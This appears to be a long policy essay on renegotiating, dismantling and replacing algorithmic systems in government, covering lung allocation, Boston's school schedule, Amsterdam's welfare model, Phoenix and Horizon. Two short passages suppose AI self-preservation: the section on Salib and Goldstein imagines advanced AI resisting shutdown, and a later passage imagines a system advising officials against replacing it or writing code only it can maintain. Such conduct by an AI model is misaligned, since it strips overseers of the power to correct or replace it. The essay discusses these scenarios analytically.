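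The OPTN's next revision was much less popular. Organ recovery organisations sometimes skip the next patient on the list, often because they fear the organ will go to waste. HRSA found that this had become more common after the new lung score began. In July 2025 it paused work on extending continuous distribution to other organs, according to its *Modernization in Action* (2025). In November the network's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure, and cut all the other weights in proportion.

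Those five points can change which patient gets the offer. In an invented example, one patient leads another by 6 points on everything except distance, but the second is closer and rates 0.5 higher on the distance scale. Under the 2023 weights, being closer is worth 5 points, so the first patient gets the offer. Under the new weights, the first patient's lead shrinks to 5.67 points and being closer is worth 7.5, so the second patient gets it. This example ignores that the real change also replaced the distance scale.

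Patient groups have campaigned against the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) argues that the board overrode a unanimous lung committee and will increase deaths among patients who are hard to match. Minutes from OPTN (2025) show that the whole committee was uncomfortable with changing the score, partly because out-of-sequence offers were already falling back towards their earlier level. But the committee also voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15% with a new distance scale would be the most responsible choice if the board insisted on acting. The committee's limited modelling linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list.

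The critics have a better case about the procedure. In November 2025 the board used an emergency power to act before asking the public, yet the change took effect only in May 2026, almost six months later. At the same meeting, the board discussed a 30-day comment period for an unrelated safety proposal, so it could have held a quick consultation on lungs. It took comments until 3 July 2026, when the new weights were already in use. The weights lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them. The OPTN is still considering a composite score for hearts.

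### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston tried to change its objective before introducing a new school timetable. The school district wanted teenagers to start later, because research links extra sleep to better learning, and fewer young children to finish late in the afternoon. It also had to control the cost of school buses, which each serve several schools in turn. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote an algorithm that set school hours and bus routes together.

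The plan did very well by its own aims. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that it would have raised the share of high-school students with later starts from 27% to over 94%. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, 2019) reports that the School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December, making it the first reform of start times in 30 years.

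But the plan gave new hours to 84% of the city's 125 schools. The Mendell Elementary School's start time would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m., according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Parents objected that young children would finish so early that families would have to pay for more after-school care or work less. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan on 22 December, writing that it had disrupted families more than the district intended (GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017)).

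The district had consulted people through a survey that, according to slides from Boston Public Schools, reached about 2,100 staff and the parents of about 7,500 students. But people can easily agree that teenagers need sleep before they know how a new timetable will affect them, and parents could see when their own child would start only once the timetable was finished. The survey had also found parents with opposing preferences within every school, so no timetable could have pleased everyone. Limiting how far any school's start time could move in one year might have made the plan easier to accept, but it would have meant fewer late starts for teenagers.

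Dropping the plan also disadvantaged some people. Chang said the existing hours still contained "institutional inequities", and a press account quoted by Best Practice AI says that schools in whiter, richer areas were more likely to have the hours parents wanted. But local civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, also opposed the plan and rejected the district's claim that the new hours would be fairer, as the parents' group Quest Parents documented. The district kept using the MIT team's bus-routing algorithm, which had cut the fleet by 7% (*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*) and gave parents much less reason to object than the new hours did.

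### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model that would be fairer and more accurate than its staff at choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The model, Smart Check, calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications that scored above the threshold went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city predicted in the Dutch algorithm register that the model would treat groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

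Amsterdam had to decide what "fair" meant. These figures for the first version come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
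| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more often a mistake. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

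By that standard the first version failed. When the city tested it on past applications, people with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. Developers then changed how much each past case counted in the training data, which removed most of that gap. The change also widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants.

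From June to August 2023 the city used the revised model on all new applications. The bias by nationality returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was supposed to produce fewer and better-aimed investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and the chance that one was justified hardly changed. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but would not obviously have corrected the new bias. The city shelved the model in late November 2023 and returned to a manual process that was also biased, including more wrongful investigations of women than of men.

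Claimants had little control over any of this. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the model with Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw, reported that the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. Members objected, but the city went ahead with the pilot. The city was willing to reconsider how the model's mistakes fell on different groups, but kept the aim of finding suspicious applicants. A larger renegotiation might have considered using the same data to find people missing out on benefits.

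Amsterdam's failure is therefore only partly evidence against renegotiation. It shows that agreeing on an objective is not enough, because a model that meets a target on old data may miss it on new applicants. The city learned this within months because it ran a short pilot, measured the results and was prepared to stop.

### Contract terms that allow a change of aim

An agency can't renegotiate an objective it can't inspect. The school district in Houston, Texas, used secret software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their students' test results. The district could not check the scores. Teachers sued, claiming that this denied them due process, and in 2017 a federal judge let the claim go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. A contract that gives the agency and its auditors access to the code, the training data and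 records of individual decisions would avoid this problem.

The agency also needs the right to change the rules at an affordable price. Houston told its teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying for the whole analysis again, and might change everyone else's scores. An agency is much better off if its own staff can edit weights and thresholds, or if the contract fixes the price and deadline for changes. Otherwise the supplier can in effect charge a fee for every change of policy.

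Exit rights matter even to an agency that hopes to keep its supplier, because a supplier has less reason to agree to changes if its customer can't leave. Useful contract terms include data in a format that other software can read, permission to keep running the system during a handover, and paid help with the move. The Dutch tax authority requested a similar right, wider access to the source code of its VAT software, though source code is of limited use without people who understand it.

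Official guidance covers some of these points. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, including through terms on moving data and models elsewhere. The EU's model clauses for buying AI cover documentation, audits and rights to data sets, but leave general questions of intellectual property and payment to the rest of the contract. AUTO-WELF recommends that councils of citizens review major purchases. The purchasing stage is a sensible time to involve the public, because an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract.

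In organ allocation, changing the formula has so far been easier than changing the organisation that runs it. One non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the whole network under a single contract for more than 35 years, and Congress passed a law to open the work to others. HRSA has since separated the network's board from UNOS, taken over fee collection, and moved patient safety work to another contractor. But in December 2025 it gave UNOS a new contract to keep running the matching system, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The following month, government auditors asked for a detailed plan and firmer milestones (King & Spalding's *GAO Recommends Reforms to Organ Transplantation Oversight* (2026)).

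### Bargaining with the AI itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed a much more literal kind of negotiation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they imagine advanced AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. People might want to switch such a system off, and the system might want to prevent this, so each side would have a reason to strike first. Promising peace would not help much, because neither side could rely on the other's promise.

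Salib and Goldstein suggest giving these systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI could then do work for an agreed payment, and a court could enforce the deal. Each trade would be small, but together they would give both humans and AIs something to lose by fighting.

The argument assumes that courts can enforce deals against both sides and that the AI can't just take what it wants. It also assumes that the AI has lasting goals, plans ahead, understands an agreement and values what it gets in return. A benefits engine or a lung score does none of these things. Officials who dislike such a system's objective can rewrite it unless something prevents them, usually the law, the supplier or tangled code, and offering the software a deal would not remove any of those obstacles.

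Nobody appears to have applied the proposal to public administration. It could become relevant if governments handed services to AI agents that pursued their own goals and resisted having those goals changed. Even then, a bargain between an agency and its software would not give claimants a say, and terms that suited both parties could harm them.

### Conflicts that consultation cannot settle

Critics of consultation argue that it can't eliminate opposing interests. Only one patient can receive a given donated lung, and a later school start for teenagers meant an earlier one for many small children. People may also favour aims that make their own work easier. In the 2020 lung exercise, staff of the organ recovery organisations, who arrange the transport, gave placement efficiency more weight than any other group did.

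Negotiation is more likely to succeed when a change creates gains to share. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) presents a mathematical model of regions that combine their organ waiting lists. Combining lists reduces waste, because an organ that suits nobody nearby may suit someone further away, so every region can benefit. But a policy that treats all patients equally may take so many organs from a region with plenty of donors that its own patients do worse than before. The paper's solution is to redistribute only as much as the gains allow, which would keep every region willing to take part but leave well-supplied regions with some of the advantage they started with.

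Boston might have used its gains in this way. The district promised to spend its bus savings in classrooms, which did little for a family facing a new bill for after-school care. Paying for some of that care might have won over more parents, if the savings were large enough.

When there isn't enough to compensate the losers, somebody has to decide who loses. Decision-makers can learn from consultation who will lose and how badly, but a body with the authority to choose must still do so, and people need a way to challenge its choice. Boston's parents could force a reversal because the city government had to answer to them. People who need welfare or a lung transplant are fewer, poorer or sicker, and have much less power to force one.

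This makes the other part of the objection more serious, that officials may consult people to make a decision they have already taken look respectable. Amsterdam could truthfully say that it had consulted claimants, although their representatives had opposed the project. The lung board's comment period came too late to influence whether the new weights took effect. According to OPTN (2026), a web fault hid new comments for two weeks, though staff promptly ordered a repair and there is no sign that anyone suppressed them on purpose.

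Agencies could make consultation harder to ignore by deciding in advance who may change an objective, how long the public has to comment first, and when the people affected can block or delay a change. The transplant society AST (2021) asked the OPTN what process it would use to change the weights in its new scores, and whether the public could comment. In July 2026, LifeLink of Georgia, an organ recovery organisation, was still asking the board to explain why it had departed from its own experts' advice.

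## What breaks when a system is switched off

The main argument against dismantling an embedded system is that payments and other services may stop with it. This worry was behind the South African government's warning of "administrative paralysis". Supporters of dismantling reply that governments have already abandoned many harmful systems without interrupting anyone's payments. Both sides can find good examples because systems differ in how heavily other work depends on them and in whether anyone can do the same job another way.

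### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) studies how small faults grow into disasters, with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as the main case. Perrow calls a process tightly coupled if it has to finish within a certain time once it has started, and lists other signs of tight coupling that apply easily to public services.

| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
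|---|---|---|
| Delay | The work can't wait | The work can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Can change |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
| Spare staff, supplies and equipment | Few | Some |
| Substitutes | Only those that someone planned in advance | People can often improvise |

A benefit payment is tightly coupled by most of these tests. It has a due date, the agency has to check eligibility before it calculates the amount, and there is usually only one practical way to pay a million people. A score that picks out claims for a fraud check is loosely coupled. If it were switched off, officials could choose claims at random or check them a week later.

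In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that a system will have accidents that people can neither foresee nor prevent if it is both tightly coupled and complex, meaning that its parts affect each other in ways nobody expects. This is too pessimistic for a planned shutdown, because an agency can choose the date, warn people and try out the alternative first. It can also loosen the coupling, for example by keeping spare staff or a second way of making payments. As *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) notes, loosely coupled systems can absorb a failure without becoming unstable.

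### A simple model of spreading failure

Suppose that each service that fails brings down R others on average. One failure then leads to R more, those lead to R × R more, and so on. The expected total, including the first service, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

If T is this total, then RT is R + R² + R³ + …, the same sum without the 1 at the start. When R is below 1, T − RT = 1, so T = 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.5 the total is 2, the original service and one other. At R = 0.9 it is 10. If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and failures stop only when somebody contains them or no services are left to fail.

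These totals are averages. With R at 0.9, many shutdowns might bring down nothing else while a few bring down dozens of services.

The model assumes that every service has the same average number of dependents, that failures start in one place and spread independently, that no service fails twice, and that nobody finds a workaround before the failure spreads. None of these assumptions holds in real governments. A payment engine may support twenty services and a chatbot none, so the average is a poor estimate for either. If two failed services both feed a third, the model counts the third twice and overstates the damage.

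Agencies seldom know R even roughly. To estimate it, they would need a full list of what depends on what, including links where a person retypes data. Records of past breakdowns would help, but big breakdowns are rare and one incident is weak evidence. R also depends on how long the outage lasts, because a pension office can manage without its address database for an hour but perhaps not for a month.

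A small error in estimating R matters most when R is high. An agency unsure whether R is 0.8 or 0.9 can't tell whether to expect 5 failures or 10.

The model is more useful for showing how much a fallback helps. If R is 0.9 and half the services that would have failed can carry on by other means, R falls to 0.45 and the expected total falls from 10 to about 1.8. If R starts at 0.5, halving it reduces the total only from 2 to about 1.3. Fallbacks therefore help most where services depend heavily on each other, though they are probably also hardest to arrange there.

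### England's exam grades

Many of the cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues counted were never in use or only advised staff, so those cases understate the harm of switching off software that pays people. England's 2020 exam algorithm is a more demanding case because it decided the results of a whole year group.

The pandemic forced the government to cancel exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and used a statistical model to standardise the results. *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* explains that teachers vary a good deal in how generously they grade. All the teaching unions supported the approach, and 89% of consultation respondents agreed with its aims.

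That support ended after the results came out. Four days after A-level students received the model's grades, the government announced that it was dropping them, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Roger Taylor announced on 17 August that students would instead get the school's grade or the model's, whichever was higher (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020).

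Ofqual could act this fast because it already had the schools' grades to use instead. Time was short, since universities needed results before term began. The model was also new, so staff had not forgotten how to work without it and no other software had come to depend on it. Nor had the model malfunctioned. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* quotes Taylor as saying that the approach failed to win public confidence even where it worked exactly as intended.

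Dropping the model removed a limit on how far grades could rise. Before results day, Ofqual had told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that schools' grades were more generous overall than past performance would suggest. The model would have kept the average rise on 2019 to about 2% at A-level and 1% at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. Without it, a student with a strict teacher could also get a lower grade than an equally good student with a lenient one.

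Because students could keep the higher grade, nobody's grade fell when the system was withdrawn. An agency that shares out a fixed number of care hours can't make that offer. The English case shows that a government can withdraw a high-stakes system within days if it already has another set of decisions to use instead. It is weaker evidence about systems that divide a limited budget or have run for decades.

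An attempt to switch a system off can also fail because the system keeps running. Australia's penalty software led to 45 more cancelled payments after officials had supposedly paused it.

### South Korea's data-centre fire

On 26 September 2025, a fire in a server room at the National Information Resources Service, a state data centre in Daejeon, took down 647 government systems at once and destroyed 96 of them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*. Nearly two weeks later, the government corrected its initial count of affected systems from 647 to 709, the same paper reported in *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. Because the government needed that long to count the systems that had failed, it is unlikely to have a good estimate of R.

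A fire at a South Korean government data centre cut off access to Government24, the main website for public services, and to Korea Post. The centre also handled identity checks and public records, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* (2025). The outage disrupted the mobile ID that people used for internet banking and affected the customs, police and fire agencies, among other organisations. By the third day, Government24 and Korea Post's financial and postal systems were recovering, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025).

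Twenty-one days after the NIRS fire, 357 of the 709 disrupted systems were working again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. The government had ranked its systems in four grades of importance, and it had restored 31 of the 40 in the top grade and 139 of the 340 in the lowest. The ranking evidently helped, but nine top-grade systems were still down.

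By 14 November, only 13 systems remained to be restored (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*). The last three came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire (*'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*). In the first days, the government had expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 systems that the fire damaged directly (Lee 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*).

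Most of the systems stopped because they were in the same data centre, so the fire is not a good measurement of R. On the first count, 551 had no direct damage, and staff planned to restart them in sequence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. If the 96 destroyed systems had brought down all the others, the formula would give 96/(1 − R) = 709, and R would be about 0.86, but here that figure would mostly reflect how many systems the government kept in one place.

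Some services did depend on others, as in the model. One of the 39 disrupted systems at the national statistics agency sends figures from 437 organisations to a public website, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Data Agency Fully Restores All Systems Disrupted by NIRS Fire*. While it was down, none of those organisations could use it to send figures to the site.

Manual substitutes work for only some of these services. Someone who can't prove their identity with their phone may still have a plastic card. But a clerk who can't open the register can't do much with a paper form, because the information that should go on it is in the register. Fallbacks for services that depend on a register need a separate copy of the data as well as staff.

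A prepared withdrawal would do less harm than the fire did. The fire came without warning and stopped hundreds of systems at once, including some that might have filled in for others. An agency that withdraws one system can choose the date, warn the public and leave the rest running.

In another respect the fire may understate the harm of removing a system for good, because people can put off many errands for a few weeks if they expect the service to come back. So the Korean figures are more useful for judging how long an unprepared government takes to rebuild than for predicting the harm from a planned removal.

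### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada got rid of experienced staff before its new payroll software worked. Until 2016, a 40-year-old system paid 290,000 federal employees, with the help of about 2,000 pay advisors who entered changes and corrected mistakes. The government replaced the system with software called Phoenix and, at the same time, moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It cut about 1,200 advisor posts and gave the centre 460.

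The government expected to save C$70 million a year, mainly through these cuts. Each advisor had handled pay for an average of 184 employees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The plan assumed 200 after the move and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 the advisors in Miramichi, many of them new to the work, were handling about 150 each. The centre therefore had capacity for only 69,000 of the 92,000 employees already assigned to it, but the executives in charge still sent it another 92,000.

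The executives had also cut the software to fit the budget. IBM had priced it at C$274 million but the government had approved only C$155 million, so the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the ability to process back pay. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial in one department because of major defects.

In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with departments whose pay was simple and running the old pay system alongside Phoenix in case something went wrong. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the Phoenix executives did not consider this advice before the launch. The contingency plan was less than two weeks old and nobody had tested it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

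By then the old system was hardly a fallback any more. The government had in effect set a date for losing it, whether or not Phoenix was ready. In January 2016 officials warned senior colleagues that they lacked the money and the pay advisors to keep the old system going. The advisors' job-loss notices took effect on 1 April 2016, and delaying them would have broken agreements with the unions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2018), a study by the consultants Goss Gilroy. The government could have sought an exception, but only at the highest level. It had made no formal arrangements for departing advisors to pass on what they knew, and newcomers could need several years to master the work.

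Outstanding pay requests at the pay centre rose from 95,600 just before Phoenix launched to 494,500 in June 2017, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). About 51% of employees had an error in their 19 April 2017 pay.

But requests had already more than doubled in the year before the launch, from about 41,800. Some of this growth came from departments handing over their files, but auditors also found that centralisation was making the backlog worse. Canada changed the staff, location and software together, so nobody can say exactly how much of the damage each change caused.

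Phoenix never shut down, but for many years it made payments that were wrong or late. This harm would not show up in a model that counts failed services. An agency that loses its experienced staff may be more likely to face this slower kind of failure than the sudden stop that warnings about cascading failure tend to describe.

Auditors and reporters pay far more attention to a disastrous replacement than to one that works, so the case is no guide to how often replacements fail. But it does show that an agency can lose the ability to return to its old system before it has even switched on the new one.

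Ten years later, the government is still clearing the backlog. On 25 March 2026 the pay centre had 206,000 transactions waiting, 92,000 of them more than a year old, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). It had aimed to have none that old by that month.

The department's figures look better than the auditors'. In September 2025 the department counted about 186,000 transactions that had missed its deadlines. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) put the backlog at over 233,000, because it included time and transactions that the department leaves out. The department reports pay accuracy of 98.4%, while auditors found that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay at some point in 2024–25. These two figures may be compatible, because if 1.6% of paycheques were wrong and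 errors fell at random, about a third of employees would have at least one wrong paycheque in a year of 26 paydays.

The government is replacing Phoenix with a commercial product called Dayforce. The preliminary cost estimate is over C$4.2 billion, excluding departments' own spending on the move. The pay department started testing with real employee data in June 2026 and plans to move three organisations in 2027, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026). The other departments and agencies are due to follow by March 2031, and both systems will run until then. Staff compare what the two systems would pay the same employees.

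This time the government is doing much of what Gartner recommended in 2016. But in January 2026 the department cut three years from the schedule, partly because running two systems is complicated and expensive. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that this leaves less time for testing and clearing the backlog, so old errors could end up in the new system.

### Australia's child support system

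Australia avoided Canada's worst problem by keeping its old child support system running. In 2013 the Department of Human Services began replacing Cuba, the ageing software that calculated how much separated parents owed. The new system, Pluto, was supposed to do everything Cuba did, but the department fell behind and launched only the screens that staff used. The calculations still ran in Cuba, as officials explained in CIO Australia's *DHS's new child services system Pluto over budget, unfinished*. Staff had to copy information between the two systems.

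Deloitte reviewed the project in April 2018. It rejected both returning to Cuba permanently and starting again with a different commercial product, according to iTnews' *Human Services told to fix broken child support IT system immediately*. It recommended building on Pluto, which it thought the department could make fit for purpose with significant investment.

Deloitte supported its preferred option partly by citing the money already spent, which doesn't justify spending more. Its better reasons were that staff were already using Pluto and the department was moving other work to the same supplier's software. Deloitte also stood to gain from this option, because it had a A$6.5 million deal to upgrade the system.

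For the short term, though, Deloitte recommended sending most staff back to the old system, Cuba, and leaving the new one, Pluto, to the teams that dealt with new customers. The department did roughly this, according to iTnews' *DHS boots staff off new SAP child support system*. Australia could go back because Cuba was still running and staff still knew how to use it, an option Canada didn't have once its advisors were gone.

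The retreat gave the department time to finish the replacement, but it did not do so. iTnews' *DHS claims urgent child support IT problems fixed* reports that the department later said it had fixed the most urgent faults, while the wider overhaul stayed on hold after more than A$130 million of spending. Undated instructions for staff at Services Australia, which now runs child support, still send some work through the Cuba system.

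Running two systems also gave less protection than it seemed to, because Pluto needed Cuba to do the calculations and could not stand in for it. In 2018 both went down together and staff resorted to pen and paper, according to iTnews' *Outage locks DHS workers out of child care system*, which relied on the union's account. The union said the outage lasted several days. The department called this "simply incorrect" and admitted only to intermittent problems, according to CIO Australia's *DHS suffers four day system outage, union claims*.

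## Whether control becomes locked in when a system stays

Australia still depended on its old child support software years after it began replacing it. People who want harmful systems dismantled quickly fear that such continued dependence is typical.

The history of old government software gives considerable support to the fear that control becomes locked in when a system stays. Some researchers go further and expect advanced AI to leave whole populations unable to change what their governments do, though that claim is based mostly on forecasts.

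### How use raises the cost of leaving

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how users can get stuck with a technology. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Arthur imagined buyers arriving one at a time, in random order, to choose between two rival technologies, A and B. Some buyers naturally prefer A and others B.

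Suppose someone who prefers technology A gets 10 points from A and 6 from technology B, plus one point for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. Once B has five more buyers than A, even this person does better with B, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. From then on everybody buys B, so its lead keeps growing. A chance run of early buyers who prefer B is enough to cause this, so the winner need not be the better technology.

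Arthur traced increasing returns to high set-up costs, learning, the advantages of using what others use, and people's expectations about which technology will win. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is even more prone to increasing returns than markets are. Unlike a company, a benefits office has no rivals that could take its customers if it sticks with a bad technology. Politicians also often leave office before a long-term investment produces benefits, and lawmakers deliberately make many rules hard to change.

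Years of use can lock a single agency into a system, much as a crowd of buyers can lock a market into a technology. Staff learn the system's screens, records pile up in its format, and programmers and lawmakers write new rules to fit it. In an invented example, a better system would save an agency £2 million a year, or £20 million over ten years. Switching would cost £8 million at the start, and each year of using the old system adds another £2 million for retraining, converting records and rewriting rules. After t years the cost is 8 + 2t million pounds, which reaches £20 million after six years. From then on switching no longer saves money overall, even though the better system would still cut running costs by £2 million a year.

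A minister who counts only the next four years of savings, £8 million, would see no net gain from switching even at the start. Waiting for better evidence about the system also makes it harder to change, a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. The example leaves out that old software usually gets more expensive to run, which strengthens the case for switching. It also ignores harm to claimants, which may justify switching at a financial loss.

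An agency can be locked in to its own routine because its staff no longer know another way to do the work, or to a supplier because only that company can run or change the software. In principle, an AI system's own behavior could also lock an agency in, for example if the system advised officials against replacing it or wrote code that only it could maintain. These kinds of lock-in need different remedies, since retraining staff does not remove a supplier's exclusive rights, and a new supplier may keep running the same bad software.

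### Britain's Post Office Horizon system

Britain's Post Office signed a contract with Fujitsu in July 1999 for Horizon, the software its branches use for sales and accounts. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing. More than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, faced wrongful prosecution, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. Horizon had no formal authority to decide cases, but prosecutors relied on its figures so heavily that the figures largely determined the outcome of many of them.

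In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Seven years later, branches still use it. The Post Office tried to build its own replacement but gave up in 2025 and looked for outside suppliers, in a plan worth £492 million including VAT, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

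Meanwhile, the Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's contract. *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) added £41 million for the year to March 2027 and warned that another six to twelve months might be necessary. The extension brought the contract's value from about £847 million originally to £2.479 billion, a figure that allows for inflation.

The Post Office gave technical reasons for staying. Horizon combines five systems, uses outdated programming languages and is built as a single block that is hard to change. No product on the market met all the Post Office's needs without a lot of development. Changing contractors would also risk losing know-how and disrupting the service.

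The Post Office had a motive to stress these difficulties, because procurement law let it extend the contract without a new competition only if changing contractor was impractical for economic or technical reasons. In the same notice, it said it was already choosing another company to run Horizon. The Post Office did depend on Fujitsu, but only for as long as a handover would take.

The law also limits an extension to 50% of the contract's original value, and the Post Office calculated that this one came to about 4.8%. Because the limit applies to each extension separately, an agency can stay with a supplier almost indefinitely by adding one year at a time.

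In 2026 the Post Office signed a contract with the consulting firm Accenture to take over the running of Horizon, with Fujitsu staying until an exit date is agreed. Its tender put the work at £269 million before VAT, for five years from July 2026 and possibly two more. The contract for the new till software took longer, and Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported on 30 June that it was still unsigned. The Post Office signed it with OneView Commerce that summer, along with a separate agreement with another software company, Escher. The Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* announces a phased introduction but gives no dates.

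The Post Office may therefore stop relying on Fujitsu years before it stops using Horizon. If Accenture serves its full five years, a company could still be maintaining the software 32 years after the original contract. Some of the new deals also create fresh dependence on suppliers. In 2026 the Post Office announced a £45 million contract for back-office software support without holding a competition, saying that only one supplier had the necessary rights and technical ability.

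However, the Post Office was able to stop the worst of the harm while still dependent on Horizon. It stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters over Horizon shortfalls in 2015 but kept the software. According to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026), redress had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026 and 87% of claims were settled. That redress is more than three times the budget for replacing Horizon. A replacement in 2025 couldn't have undone those cases, but the comparison suggests that an early exit would have cost little relative to the damage.

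### What old software costs to keep

Horizon is famous because it went so badly wrong, so it can't show how common lock-in is. Official figures on legacy systems cover more systems but are surprisingly poor. In June 2026, British ministers were still using a 2024 estimate that 28% of central government systems are legacy. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) suspended its reporting on legacy systems in 2025 because of the burden on departments, and had no full account of what departments had since repaired or retired.

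DSIT also told MPs that the 2024 data were incomplete and a poor guide to where staff waste the most time on workarounds, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Computer Weekly quoted a committee of MPs who found it "wholly unacceptable" that DSIT did not know how many legacy systems the government had. The Government Digital Service planned to start collecting better data in autumn 2026, according to its *Understanding our digital systems*, and until it does, nobody can say whether the problem is growing.

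The official figures for upkeep also conflict. According to the UK government's 2025 review, legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones. The review cited the tax authority's contracts for software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2026), a minister put the extra cost at around 40%. The larger figure probably describes some of the worst cases, and the smaller one is probably an average.

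The size of the gap in maintenance costs matters a great deal for lock-in. Suppose an old system costs £10 million a year to maintain and £50 million to replace. If that is 40% more than a modern system would cost to maintain, the modern one would cost about £7.1 million a year, and replacement would take more than 17 years to pay for itself. If the old system is three to four times as expensive to maintain, replacement would pay for itself in about seven years. An agency that keeps the old system in the first case may be making a reasonable financial choice. In the second case, it is more likely to lack the upfront money or skills to replace it.

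The British review found evidence of such shortages. Half of those surveyed said that when they had a budget for repairing old systems, their organisation frequently spent it on something else. The driver licensing agency moved money to pay for changes in policy on electric vehicles. Old systems accumulate while repairs wait, and each later repair becomes more complicated and expensive. This is close to what Arthur's theory would predict, though the evidence comes from managers' accounts and not from tracking the same systems over time.

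In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) named ten critical federal systems that most needed modernising. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reports that agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had set no date for the last.

GAO's new list of 11 systems includes four from the old one. The 11 are 41 years old on average, and the oldest is 60. The departments of Defense and Energy had no plan for modernising theirs. GAO chose the worst of 69 systems that agencies had nominated as most in need of modernising, so these are extreme cases. They show that agencies do sometimes move off old systems, but that it can take a long time. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system, and abandoned the first three attempts.

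According to GAO, about 80% of the more than $100 billion the US federal government spends on technology each year goes on running existing systems. This often-cited figure is a poor measure of lock-in, because new systems need running too and GAO could not tell how much of the money went on old ones. The British review found that the DWP and NHS England spend as much as 70 to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep, but that heavily regulated private industries also spend 67 to 70%.

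### New Zealand's benefits ministry

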